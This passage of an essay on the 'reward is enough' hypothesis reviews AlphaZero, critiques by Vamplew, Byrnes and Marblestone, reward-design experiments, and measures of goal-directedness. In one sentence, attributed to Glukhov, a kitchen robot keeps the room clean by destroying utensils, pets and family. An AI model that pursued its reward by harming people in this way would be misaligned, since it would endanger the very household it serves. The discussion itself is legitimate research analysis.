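Silver and colleagues also think that a single reward explains more than a separate objective for each ability. Suppose researchers train a system to tell crocodiles from logs. Their objective defines the ability but doesn't explain why an animal would have it. An animal rewarded for staying alive has an obvious reason to tell them apart. The reward also determines how much each mistake matters. Mistaking a crocodile for a log may be more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker, but scoring a classifier on its percentage of right answers counts both mistakes equally.

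Social intelligence is another case where they expect the broader objective to do better. Game theorists often formalise it as playing an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to throw each with probability one third, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But against an opponent who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. An agent that maximises reward would exploit this weakness, while one that stuck to the equilibrium would still only break even on average.

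Separate objectives also don't specify how to combine the abilities. A robot with an excellent object recogniser and planner still needs a way for the planner to use what the recogniser finds. With a single reward, both are useful only if they increase the same total reward, so the agent has an incentive to make them work together.

The main example of a working system is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier researchers had divided Go into parts. They treated openings as sequences to memorise, shapes as pattern recognition, tactics as local search, and endgames as a problem for combinatorial game theory. They struggled to combine the parts. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings, used surprising shapes that made sense given the whole board, and played safe when it was ahead. It also learned to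 balance influence against territory, which nobody had formalised satisfactorily. In chess, the same method led to other abilities, such as keeping the pieces mobile and the king safe.

This is good evidence that one sparse reward can produce several skills that work together. But the reward in both games was for winning, so the differences in ability must have come from the environments. The comparison therefore doesn't show that other rewards would have produced the same abilities. AlphaZero's skills were also limited to board games. Silver and colleagues describe Go as a simple environment, and argue only that richer environments could produce more abilities, perhaps all of them.

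Some evidence also comes from outside board games. Robots rewarded for successful grips learned to separate an object from its neighbours, adjust a bad grip and track moving objects. None of these abilities was rewarded separately, but again they are all useful for one narrow task.

### Why prediction and human data would not be enough

Another candidate for a general objective is predicting what the system will observe next, as language models learn to predict text. Silver and colleagues object that prediction gives no basis for choosing actions. A robot might predict perfectly what would happen if it washed a plate or smashed it, and still have no reason to choose one over the other. They conclude that prediction can't be enough "in isolation". Prediction could still produce most of the abilities, however, with reward only directing them. That would be a much smaller role for reward than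 the emergence claim gives it.

Supervised learning from human examples shows a system how to act. Silver and colleagues grant that, with enough data, every human ability might conceivably emerge this way. They object that the system would be limited to what people already do and could not pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, illustrate this limit with physics. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by experimenting on the world, which a system that only imitates them doesn't do.

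Go provides a practical example. Huang and Lin recount in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and reached an Elo rating of over 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for an earlier version. AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need human games to play at this level, but removing them may not account for the whole gain, because the new program also had a different neural network.

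Finally, an agent might learn offline, from a large fixed record of past experience. Silver and colleagues doubt that this can solve problems that the record doesn't already largely solve. For example, even a lot of footage of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can try something new, find out where its knowledge is wrong and collect the data it needs.

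Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as an example of what interaction adds. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and performed at medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the argument against relying on a fixed record, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary, because AlphaProof began with it.

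### What the authors think now

Silver and Sutton cautiously repeated the single-reward argument in 2025. They wrote that a single signal, "optimised with great effectiveness", may be enough for broadly capable intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex environment often takes many skills. They also put more emphasis on the kind of reward. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, such as a student's exam results after a course of lessons. If an expert judges the lesson plan in advance instead, the agent can't discover a better method than the expert would recognise. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for following a script can't learn a better way to clean than the script describes.

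Silver and Sutton then raise a difficulty that the 2021 paper doesn't. An agent that pursues one reward does not "on the surface" look like a general-purpose assistant that users can direct towards any goal. The pebble collector might become a brilliant engineer and still have no reason to help anyone learn Spanish. They suggest a reward function that depends on the user's goal. It might return exam results for a user learning Spanish, and combine heart rate, sleep and steps for one who wants to get fitter. User feedback would adjust the function over time, which is also part of their plan for alignment. They point out that this feedback can still be seen as a single overall reward. The difficulty is about how to direct an intelligent agent, so it doesn't contradict the claim about how the agent becomes intelligent.

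Silver and Sutton's account of the history is more awkward for the emergence claim. Reinforcement learning agents equalled or beat people at Go, poker and StarCraft II, but they "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. The systems that became broadly competent were language models trained on human data. Silver and Sutton blame the simulations, which set closed problems with precisely defined rewards, while real problems are open-ended. They may well be right, but if supporters of the claim explain every narrow agent by saying its environment was too simple, the claim is hard to refute. They need to be able to say in advance which environments are rich enough.

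The answer in the McGill University course slides on the 2021 paper, used in 2025, is "yes" for the natural world and only "maybe" for some simulated ones. The slides also include a revised slogan, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". This keeps the paper's argument against learning only from recorded data, and avoids the dispute over whether a single number can express every goal. Precup is a professor at McGill, but the slides don't name a lecturer, so the slogan may not be hers.

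Silver has since left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia Capital co-led the investment, describe a system that uses no pre-training or human data and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". The phrase suggests an artificial world, though they don't describe it. Several of Silver's new colleagues have experience with such worlds. Wojciech Czarnecki, for example, worked on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. An agent that developed language or science without human data would be much stronger evidence for emergence than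 AlphaZero, provided its designers hadn't built the answers into its world.

Sutton is more sceptical of built worlds. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he says of the real world that "any simulation of it is microscopic". He means that no program can reproduce what is going on in another person's mind, or even the friction and wear in a robot's motors. His view rests on what he and Khurram Javed, a former student with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, call the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, and the agent has to keep learning as it moves to other parts. The 2021 paper used much the same reasoning to argue that no agent could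 be born knowing everything it needs.

One of the interviewers objected that several self-driving car companies train their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to build the simulation and fix it whenever it turns out not to match the road. Javed would rather have agents learn from "simulators they make themselves", which they could correct from their own experience.

Sutton doesn't think today's learning algorithms are ready for this either. Networks that learn from one continuous stream of experience tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He thinks this can be fixed, and hopes to have much better methods in the next couple of years. Until then, if an agent fails to become intelligent in the real world, the reason might simply be a poor learning algorithm. If it fails in a simulation, the reason might also be that the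 simulated world was too small.

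## The case that reward alone is not enough

Most critics of *Reward is enough* accept that intelligent agents learn from reward, but they doubt that a single simple reward can do as much as Silver and colleagues expect.

### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Scalar reward is not enough* to the reward being a scalar, or single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst and pain, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of hurting someone. Silver and colleagues had already answered that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

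Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighting rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose the kitchen robot has three ways to spend an evening, and its owner scores each for cleanliness and quiet:

| Plan | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub everything | 10 | 0 |
| Wipe and tidy | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the middle plan earns 4 whatever w is. The other two earn 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. So no weighting will make the robot choose the middle plan, even if the owner can't stand a filthy kitchen or a noisy evening.

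But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward is the lower of the two scores at the end of the evening, the plans earn 0, 4 and 0, so the robot will wipe and tidy. The example is a stronger objection to the phrase "weighted combinations" than to scalar reward.

There are some preferences that no scalar can represent. Vamplew and colleagues mention those that Debreu's continuity condition excludes, such as the preferences of an owner who considers time only when two kitchens are equally clean. This matters less when measurements are coarse. If cleanliness is a whole number of points and no job takes more than 240 minutes, a score of 1,000 per point minus the number of minutes ranks every evening as the owner would.

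Their argument about changing goals is better. A robot that receives separate signals for cleanliness and quiet can learn how to work quietly while its owner still cares only about cleanliness. If a baby arrives and the owner wants quiet, the robot can change its behaviour almost at once. A robot rewarded only for cleanliness has had no reason to learn what makes noise. Silver and colleagues could reply that this robot still observes the noise, and that learning to predict it would bring more reward in a world where owners often change their minds. That may be true, but it requires an environment that includes those changes of goal.

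Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, also worry about agents becoming too specialised. In the video game Minecraft, an agent might build a wooden fortress that suits its forest perfectly and be helpless in a desert. They would reward an agent for keeping a stock of knowledge that it can modify in many predictable ways. This reward is still one number to maximise, so their proposal is an argument about which reward to choose.

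Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive fitness, but the animals it produced pursue many things. For salt alone, they have taste receptors, signals related to ingestion and detectors that monitor the blood. Part of the prefrontal cortex may convert different rewards to a common scale, but their relative values keep changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. A scalar reward can allow for that, because the body is part of the environment and hunger can be part of the state.

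They agree that a scalar reward could produce learning, imitation and at least basic language, but doubt that it could produce subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. But an agent with a single reward would still have a reason to keep that trust if it expected to need the same person again. They also accept that an agent might develop several internal rewards while pursuing a single external one, but think it more practical for designers to supply them, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about engineering.

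### The songbird's two rewards

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing. The brain already has a circuit that judges how good a song sounds, so the obvious rule is to give more reward for better songs. But the bird also has to divide its day between practising and looking for food, and under this rule a bad singer gets the least reward for practising, even though it needs the most practice. If the designer reverses the rule, so that practice is more rewarding when the song is bad, the bird has a reason to sing badly.

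Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves slowly would get almost nothing for practising, even though it should keep practising. Byrnes recommends giving different rewards to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the voice gets more reward the better the song sounds, while the part that plans the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. According to Byrnes, evolution produced the same arrangement.

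A single reward could still favour practice, because an agent maximises its return, which includes later rewards. Suppose foraging gives a reward of 3 a day, while singing gives 1 a day for the first 20 days and 10 a day after that. With γ = 0.95 per day, singing has a return of about 85 and foraging 60, so a far-sighted bird would practise under the first rule. (With γ = 0.9 it would forage, since singing would have a return of about 21 and foraging 30.) But a young bird has no experience from which to learn that practice leads to larger rewards. Once it sang well, it would also get more reward from singing all day than from eating. A reward for surviving offspring would balance singing and eating correctly, but it would come far too late for a young bird to learn from it.

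Byrnes's other example, about perception, is a brain in which any bad experience adjusts every connection to make that experience less likely. A camper with such a brain wakes in the outback to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is what the designer wanted. He is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this kind of wishful thinking by training low-level perception to predict what the senses will receive next, without reward.

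The example depends on where the reward comes from. If the camper's reward depended only on whether spiders bit him, good eyesight would increase it. But if it depended on his own alarm at the spiders he perceives, he could increase it by perceiving less. Sutton and Barto's rule that the reward must be outside the agent's control is meant to prevent this. But an animal has to compute its rewards in its own brain, so it needs some way to stop the learning parts of the brain from altering them.

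Byrnes also objects that Silver and colleagues do not distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. If they mean that maximising reproductive success over many generations can produce intelligence, the claim is trivial, because that process produced humans. If they mean that an animal learns everything from one reward during its life, the claim is mostly false, because brains also use prediction, hard-wired circuits and additional rewards. Byrnes expects the reply that a system with all these parts "would still be RL", only a more sophisticated kind. Silver and colleagues can fairly make this reply, but it attributes less of intelligence to reward.

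### Rewards that evolution designed

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution has built many specific cost functions, or scores that learning reduces, into the brain, and that different cost functions train different parts of the cortex. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he combines this idea with Byrnes's later division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, can learn almost anything but has few useful outputs at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem.

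Rewards for survival or reproduction would arrive too late to be useful, so the steering subsystem rewards intermediate things, such as warmth, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species. Marblestone suggests that beavers might be rewarded for picking up sticks, and that young squirrels pay attention to acorns. In Silver and colleagues' example, the squirrel learns to find and bury nuts because it wants to be full, but if Marblestone is right, real squirrels get much more specific guidance than hunger.

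The best evidence for the theory comes from small brains. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the song of the bird's tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain's learning centre. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, but those regions do other jobs too, so a count of cell types can't show how many training signals they produce. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

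An innate signal can be much simpler than the ability it leads to. Marblestone describes a computational model from 2012 in which an infant starts with a detector for one object making another move. The detector labels the mover as a likely hand. Once the infant can recognise hands, it can learn to tell where people are looking, because people tend to look towards hands. This lies somewhere between the encoding and emergence claims, since evolution supplied a helpful signal without specifying the final skill of reading gaze. The songbird's signal is closer to encoding, because it rewards a particular behaviour, singing like the tutor.

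The natural reply is that all these signals serve one reward. They evolved because they led to more offspring, so they could be part of how evolution maximises reproductive success. This account of evolution is hard to fault, but it is less encouraging for an engineer, because evolution needed a vast number of lifetimes to find the signals. An engineer without that much time has to choose them by hand or find a learner that can do without them.

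### When the best reward differs from the goal

Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had run a small version of this search about a decade earlier. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) distinguished an agent's fitness, which measures its success over its whole life, from the reward it learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto ran an agent for a whole lifetime under each of thousands of rewards and looked for the one that led to the highest fitness.

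In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The best of 3,240 rewards gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents didn't eat enough.

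*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second experiment with more dramatic results. An agent was placed in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only when on the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learned a model of this world and used it to plan, but the model was built on the assumption that the current observation contained everything relevant, so it had no record of which corridors the agent had just checked.

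The experimenters added a bonus of 1 − 1/c to the reward for eating, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. They tried different mixtures of the two rewards and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments, with lives of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
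|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best mixture of eating and the bonus | 408.7 |

The agent with the designer's own goal did far worse than one that moved at random. It kept predicting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The best mixture gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147.

In another of the experiments, food appeared in boxes only from halfway through the agent's life of 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested penalised the agent slightly less at the moment it opened a box than at other times when it was hungry. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes, and could already open them when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play.

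Defenders of the emergence claim can find a reply in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010). The researchers let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching the worm could require planning eight steps ahead, and for agents that could plan at least that far, the reward for eating alone worked as well as any other. At intermediate depths the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. When the researchers hid the worm again, an agent that kept track of where it had looked ate one about every 9 steps, compared with about every 13 for the forgetful agent with its best reward. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

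On this view the bonus compensates for an agent's weakness, and better agents can do without it. But if the world is too big for any agent, as Silver and colleagues assume, the bonus might always be useful. Still, the bonus is not defined in terms of worms or corridors, and the mixture is a single number. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that the choice of reward hardly matters than against the idea that a simple reward can produce skilled behaviour.

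The best reward may also depend on the agent's environment. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), rewards evolved as simulated agents were born and died. The agents evolved smaller rewards for movement when food was scarcer or moved from time to time. Evolution stopped when there was too much food.

### What counts as reward in a person

Silver and colleagues use animals and people as examples of agents that maximise reward, but it isn't obvious what a person's reward is. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that nothing in nature awards points the way a video game does. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out that it is good. They call this the "reward paradox".

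One proposal is that people and animals track their distance from desired states, called setpoints, and that reward is the reduction in that distance. Suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If the two shortfalls combine like perpendicular distances on a map, the person is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from the setpoints. Drinking enough to quench the thirst leaves a distance of 3, for a reward of 2, and drinking more brings no further reward. Eating enough to satisfy the hunger instead leaves a distance of 4, for a reward of 1.

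Juechems and Summerfield think that people also acquire setpoints for money, status and moral worth. A school student may decide to become a lawyer and then choose actions that bring them closer to that goal, without comparing every possible future. They cite evidence that taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when business is good. They accept that the theory doesn't cover some behaviour, such as eating dessert when full. Their formula helps the emergence view against Vamplew and colleagues, because it combines many needs into one number without fixed weights. But it doesn't explain where a goal like becoming a lawyer comes from.

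The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that reward is supposed to be both a simple, innate signal from which a brain can learn and what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. If human reward consists of innate signals from things like food and sex, science and love are only ways of getting more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If it consists of achieving the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem, something else has to explain how they learned to want those things.

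de Font-Reaulx would separate the two jobs. A reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although its taste hasn't changed. In this theory, ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the signal and the target are the same. The usual learning methods still work if the signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically misleading, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness. If this is correct, people learn from reward without trying to maximise it, which makes them a poor example of what maximising a reward signal produces.

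### Objectives that lead to dead ends

Rewarding progress towards a goal can make the goal harder to reach. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. Their harder maze had dead ends near the exit, so a robot could score well by driving into one, but it had to move away from the exit to get out. In the other version, called *novelty search*, they ignored the exit and selected robots that finished where few others had been. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness solved it in only 3.

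Lehman and Stanley conclude that a search guided by an ambitious objective often gets stuck, because the intermediate steps needed to reach the objective don't resemble it. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles never learns to drive, it is stuck in the same way.

A defender of the emergence view can reply that closeness to the exit was a misleading stand-in for the real goal, much like rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces. A reward for reaching the exit wouldn't have misled the robots, though it would have given them nothing to learn from until one of them got there. A defender can also reply that novelty is itself a number that the search maximises, and that a good agent might seek novelty because doing so tends to increase its reward later, as in the worm experiment. In a closed maze, a robot soon runs out of new places other than the exit, but when Lehman and Stanley opened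 the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search rarely succeeded either.

*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) objects that the kitchen robot could keep the room clean for ever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Somebody has to rule this out, and think again whenever a toddler or a parakeet joins the household, so part of the intelligence comes from outside the robot. Glukhov also sees the hypothesis as a revival of behaviourism and of *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who pursues only wealth. One counterexample is innovators, who typically gain little or nothing from their work. This is a problem for the hypothesis if reward means money, but less of one if reward includes satisfaction. A definition that broad, however, is open to the complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is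 "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

### Which premise each view denies

The argument for emergence had three premises: that a high return in a rich environment requires certain abilities, that many different rewards require nearly the same abilities, and that some agent can learn to get such a return.

Glukhov denies the first premise, because a robot could keep the kitchen clean without any social skill by destroying the household. Vamplew and colleagues deny part of the same premise. They think an agent can do well on one fixed reward without being able to adapt when its goals change, and they count that ability as part of intelligence. On Marblestone's account, similar brains learn different skills when their innate rewards differ, which conflicts with the second premise.

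The songbird, the worms and the maze all count against the third premise. In each case the goal is clear and a suitable behaviour exists, but a learner that pursues the obvious reward may not find that behaviour. These cases weaken the claim that a designer can choose a simple reward and leave the rest to the agent, though they don't refute Silver and colleagues' account of why intelligence is useful.

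Nobody can say with confidence what reward, if any, a person maximises. This makes people weaker evidence for the premises, though it doesn't contradict any of them.

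## What evidence would tell the two claims apart

Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks that the emergence claim is too vague to mean much, and that it is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at a goal by reward. Roitblat compares this to explaining wealth by the accumulation of money, when being wealthy just means having accumulated a lot of it.

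The charge would be fair if "intelligence" meant only success at getting reward, but Silver and colleagues also predict particular abilities, such as perception, memory and language. An experimenter can test an agent's memory without looking at its reward. An agent might collect a lot of reward and still fail the memory test, so the claim could turn out false. The tests have to be precise because a phrase like "learn well" may mean different things for people and machines, as Chen (2026) warns in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

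Roitblat also compares the hypothesis to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain language by past rewards. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting once led to a reward for saying so. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the person might just as well have said "crooked" or "hideous", and Skinner could have assumed a reward for that too. Silver and colleagues distinguish their view from behaviourism because their agents can build and use an internal state. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's objection that a theory able to explain any remark after the fact can't be used to predict the next one.

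In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument about utility functions. He started from the observation that any behaviour, even aimless twitching, maximises expected utility for some utility function, according to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that such a function can rate whatever a creature did above everything else. Finding a utility function that fits the creature's behaviour is therefore no evidence that it has a goal, and doesn't help predict what it will do next.

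The encoding claim has the same character. For a deterministic policy in a finite Markov decision process it is a theorem, so no experiment could count against it. The emergence claim does have rivals, and they are about where abilities come from:

- each ability may need its own training signal, as in the research tradition that Silver and colleagues oppose;
- abilities may come mostly from structure that evolution or a designer built in;
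- abilities may come mostly from data, such as the human writing used to train language models.

Roitblat favours built-in structure as the explanation for what AlphaZero can do. Its designers gave it the rules, a network that takes a board position and returns move probabilities, and a method for searching the tree of possible moves. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns, and Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly. He adds that reward can only select among actions that already exist. This last point is weaker, because selecting among existing moves can still produce something new, such as an opening in Go. But the rest of his argument is a good reason not to attribute all of AlphaZero's abilities to its reward.

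### How long the reward is

One way to tell whether a designer has written the behaviour into the reward is to compare the reward's length with that of a script for the behaviour. Suppose the kitchen robot moves around a grid of 100 squares and can go in four directions from each. Picking one of four directions takes 2 bits, so a complete script takes 200 bits. A reward that gives 0 for the scripted move and −1 for any other has to contain the same list, plus a short rule for using it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, in any reasonable programming language, a short program can turn a policy into such a reward.

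A cleverer notation would rarely shorten a script's description much. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible scripts but fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one script in a thousand can have a description that short. A reward for reaching one particular square takes only 7 bits, enough to identify one of 100 squares.

The shorter reward is also more useful for prediction. After watching the robot on 60 squares, someone could write a reward that matches each move they saw, but it wouldn't help them predict the moves on the other 40, where 4⁴⁰ combinations are still possible. If they worked out that the robot is heading for square 37, they could predict its moves on all 40, except where there is more than one shortest route.

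In Go, the rule for deciding who has won fits into a few lines, but a description of how to play well is far longer. Each of the board's 361 points is black, white or empty, so a table with a move for every arrangement could need about 10¹⁷² entries. A neural network that plays well is far smaller than that table, but it is still a very long list of numbers, and nobody could have encoded that list in a reward of +1 or −1.

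If a reward's description is about as long as that of the policy it produces, the designer has probably supplied the behaviour, but if it is much shorter, most of the behaviour must have come from somewhere else. Object recognition trained on a reward for correct labels is an example of the first case, and skill at Go trained on wins is an example of the second.

One weakness of the criterion is that length depends on the language used. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language that abbreviates any chosen object to "0". The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. Changing the language could easily reverse a comparison of 7 bits with 200, but it would take a very contrived language to reverse the one for Go.

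A reward can also look short because it leaves the difficult part to a person. "One point if the inspector thinks the kitchen is clean" is a short sentence, but it relies on what the inspector knows about kitchens. A policy can look long even when a short description of it exists. A few lines of code could describe perfect play at Go by searching every possible continuation, but the program would never finish in practice, so a fair comparison also has to count computing time.

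### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, which responds to inputs according to a rule, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, shows the difference. As a device it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but as an agent it has a goal that takes a few words to state. If the two descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

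P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible devices, and shorter descriptions can get more weight.

One test of this used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. Each possible device chooses its next move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would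 have been enough, still counted as an agent.

Whether the triangle looks like an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was clearly an agent if the observer's model allowed goals to change, but looked more like a device if the model didn't.

Orseau and colleagues explain why computing time has to count. Without a penalty for time, a device can be a short interpreter that runs any agent, so describing an agent as a device never adds much more than the length of the interpreter. With a penalty, the problem is reversed. Almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time spent planning. They suggest counting each bit of the goal twice to compensate, which may work but is rather arbitrary.

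MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure instead how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average score, using the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does, is

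0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the measure increases with how predictable the mouse is, whichever direction it goes.

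MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about things other than the agent's own actions, such as which states it reaches. Otherwise, every deterministic policy would get the highest score because, as in the encoding claim, one could always name a goal of doing exactly what the agent does.

They tested the measure in a windy grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. The best possible policy's score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because more policies could then do well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. This matters for the emergence claim too, since an agent may earn an easy reward without any interesting abilities. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the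 agent headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. So the goal that best describes an agent may differ from the reward it maximises.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean the observer measured the wrong variables. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the world. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure is possible. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want any cheese, this particular cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always describe the goal more precisely. They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the observer's model of it.

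Looking inside the system may not tell the two claims apart either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Reading raw weights is a crude method, so a better one might succeed, but the experiment shows that a known difference in goals can be hard to find.

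Armstrong and Mindermann identify a more basic problem with inferring rewards. A person who keeps a spotless kitchen might like cleanliness and be good at achieving it, or like dirt and be perfectly bad at achieving it. Both explanations fit the behaviour and are about equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. This makes it hard to infer what reward, if any, people or animals maximise. The designer of an artificial agent chooses its reward and doesn't have to infer it, so experiments with such agents can test the emergence claim more directly.

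Still, neither measure shows how an agent acquired its behaviour. In the balloon experiments, the experimenters could script the triangle's moves, and a scripted triangle would count as an agent if it went straight to a balloon. AlphaGo's policy network learned partly from human games, so the goal of winning describes its play well but doesn't fully explain where its skill came from. An experimenter has to change the training and see which abilities change to find that out.

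### Changing the reward, then the environment

Suppose researchers build a simulated house and train identical robots in it from scratch. They reward one for clean plates, another for keeping the rooms warm, and another for collecting marbles. They then give all the robots the same tests of memory, planning and object recognition, none of which was directly rewarded. If the emergence claim is right, most of the robots will do well on most of the tests, whereas none of them should if each ability needs its own reward signal.

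The researchers would have to specify in advance the class of rewards they will draw from, and exclude rewards that depend on the abilities being tested. Otherwise they could choose three rewards so similar that the robots were bound to learn the same things. The claim covers many rewards, not all, so one failure wouldn't refute it. If 90 of 100 randomly drawn rewards led to good memory, that would support the claim, and if only five did, that would count against it.

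Keeping the house the same makes the result easier to interpret. Silver and colleagues expect many rewards in many environments to produce similar abilities, but they also write that different rewards in different environments may lead to forms of intelligence with "incomparable" abilities. If both the reward and the environment changed, almost any result would fit one of these statements.

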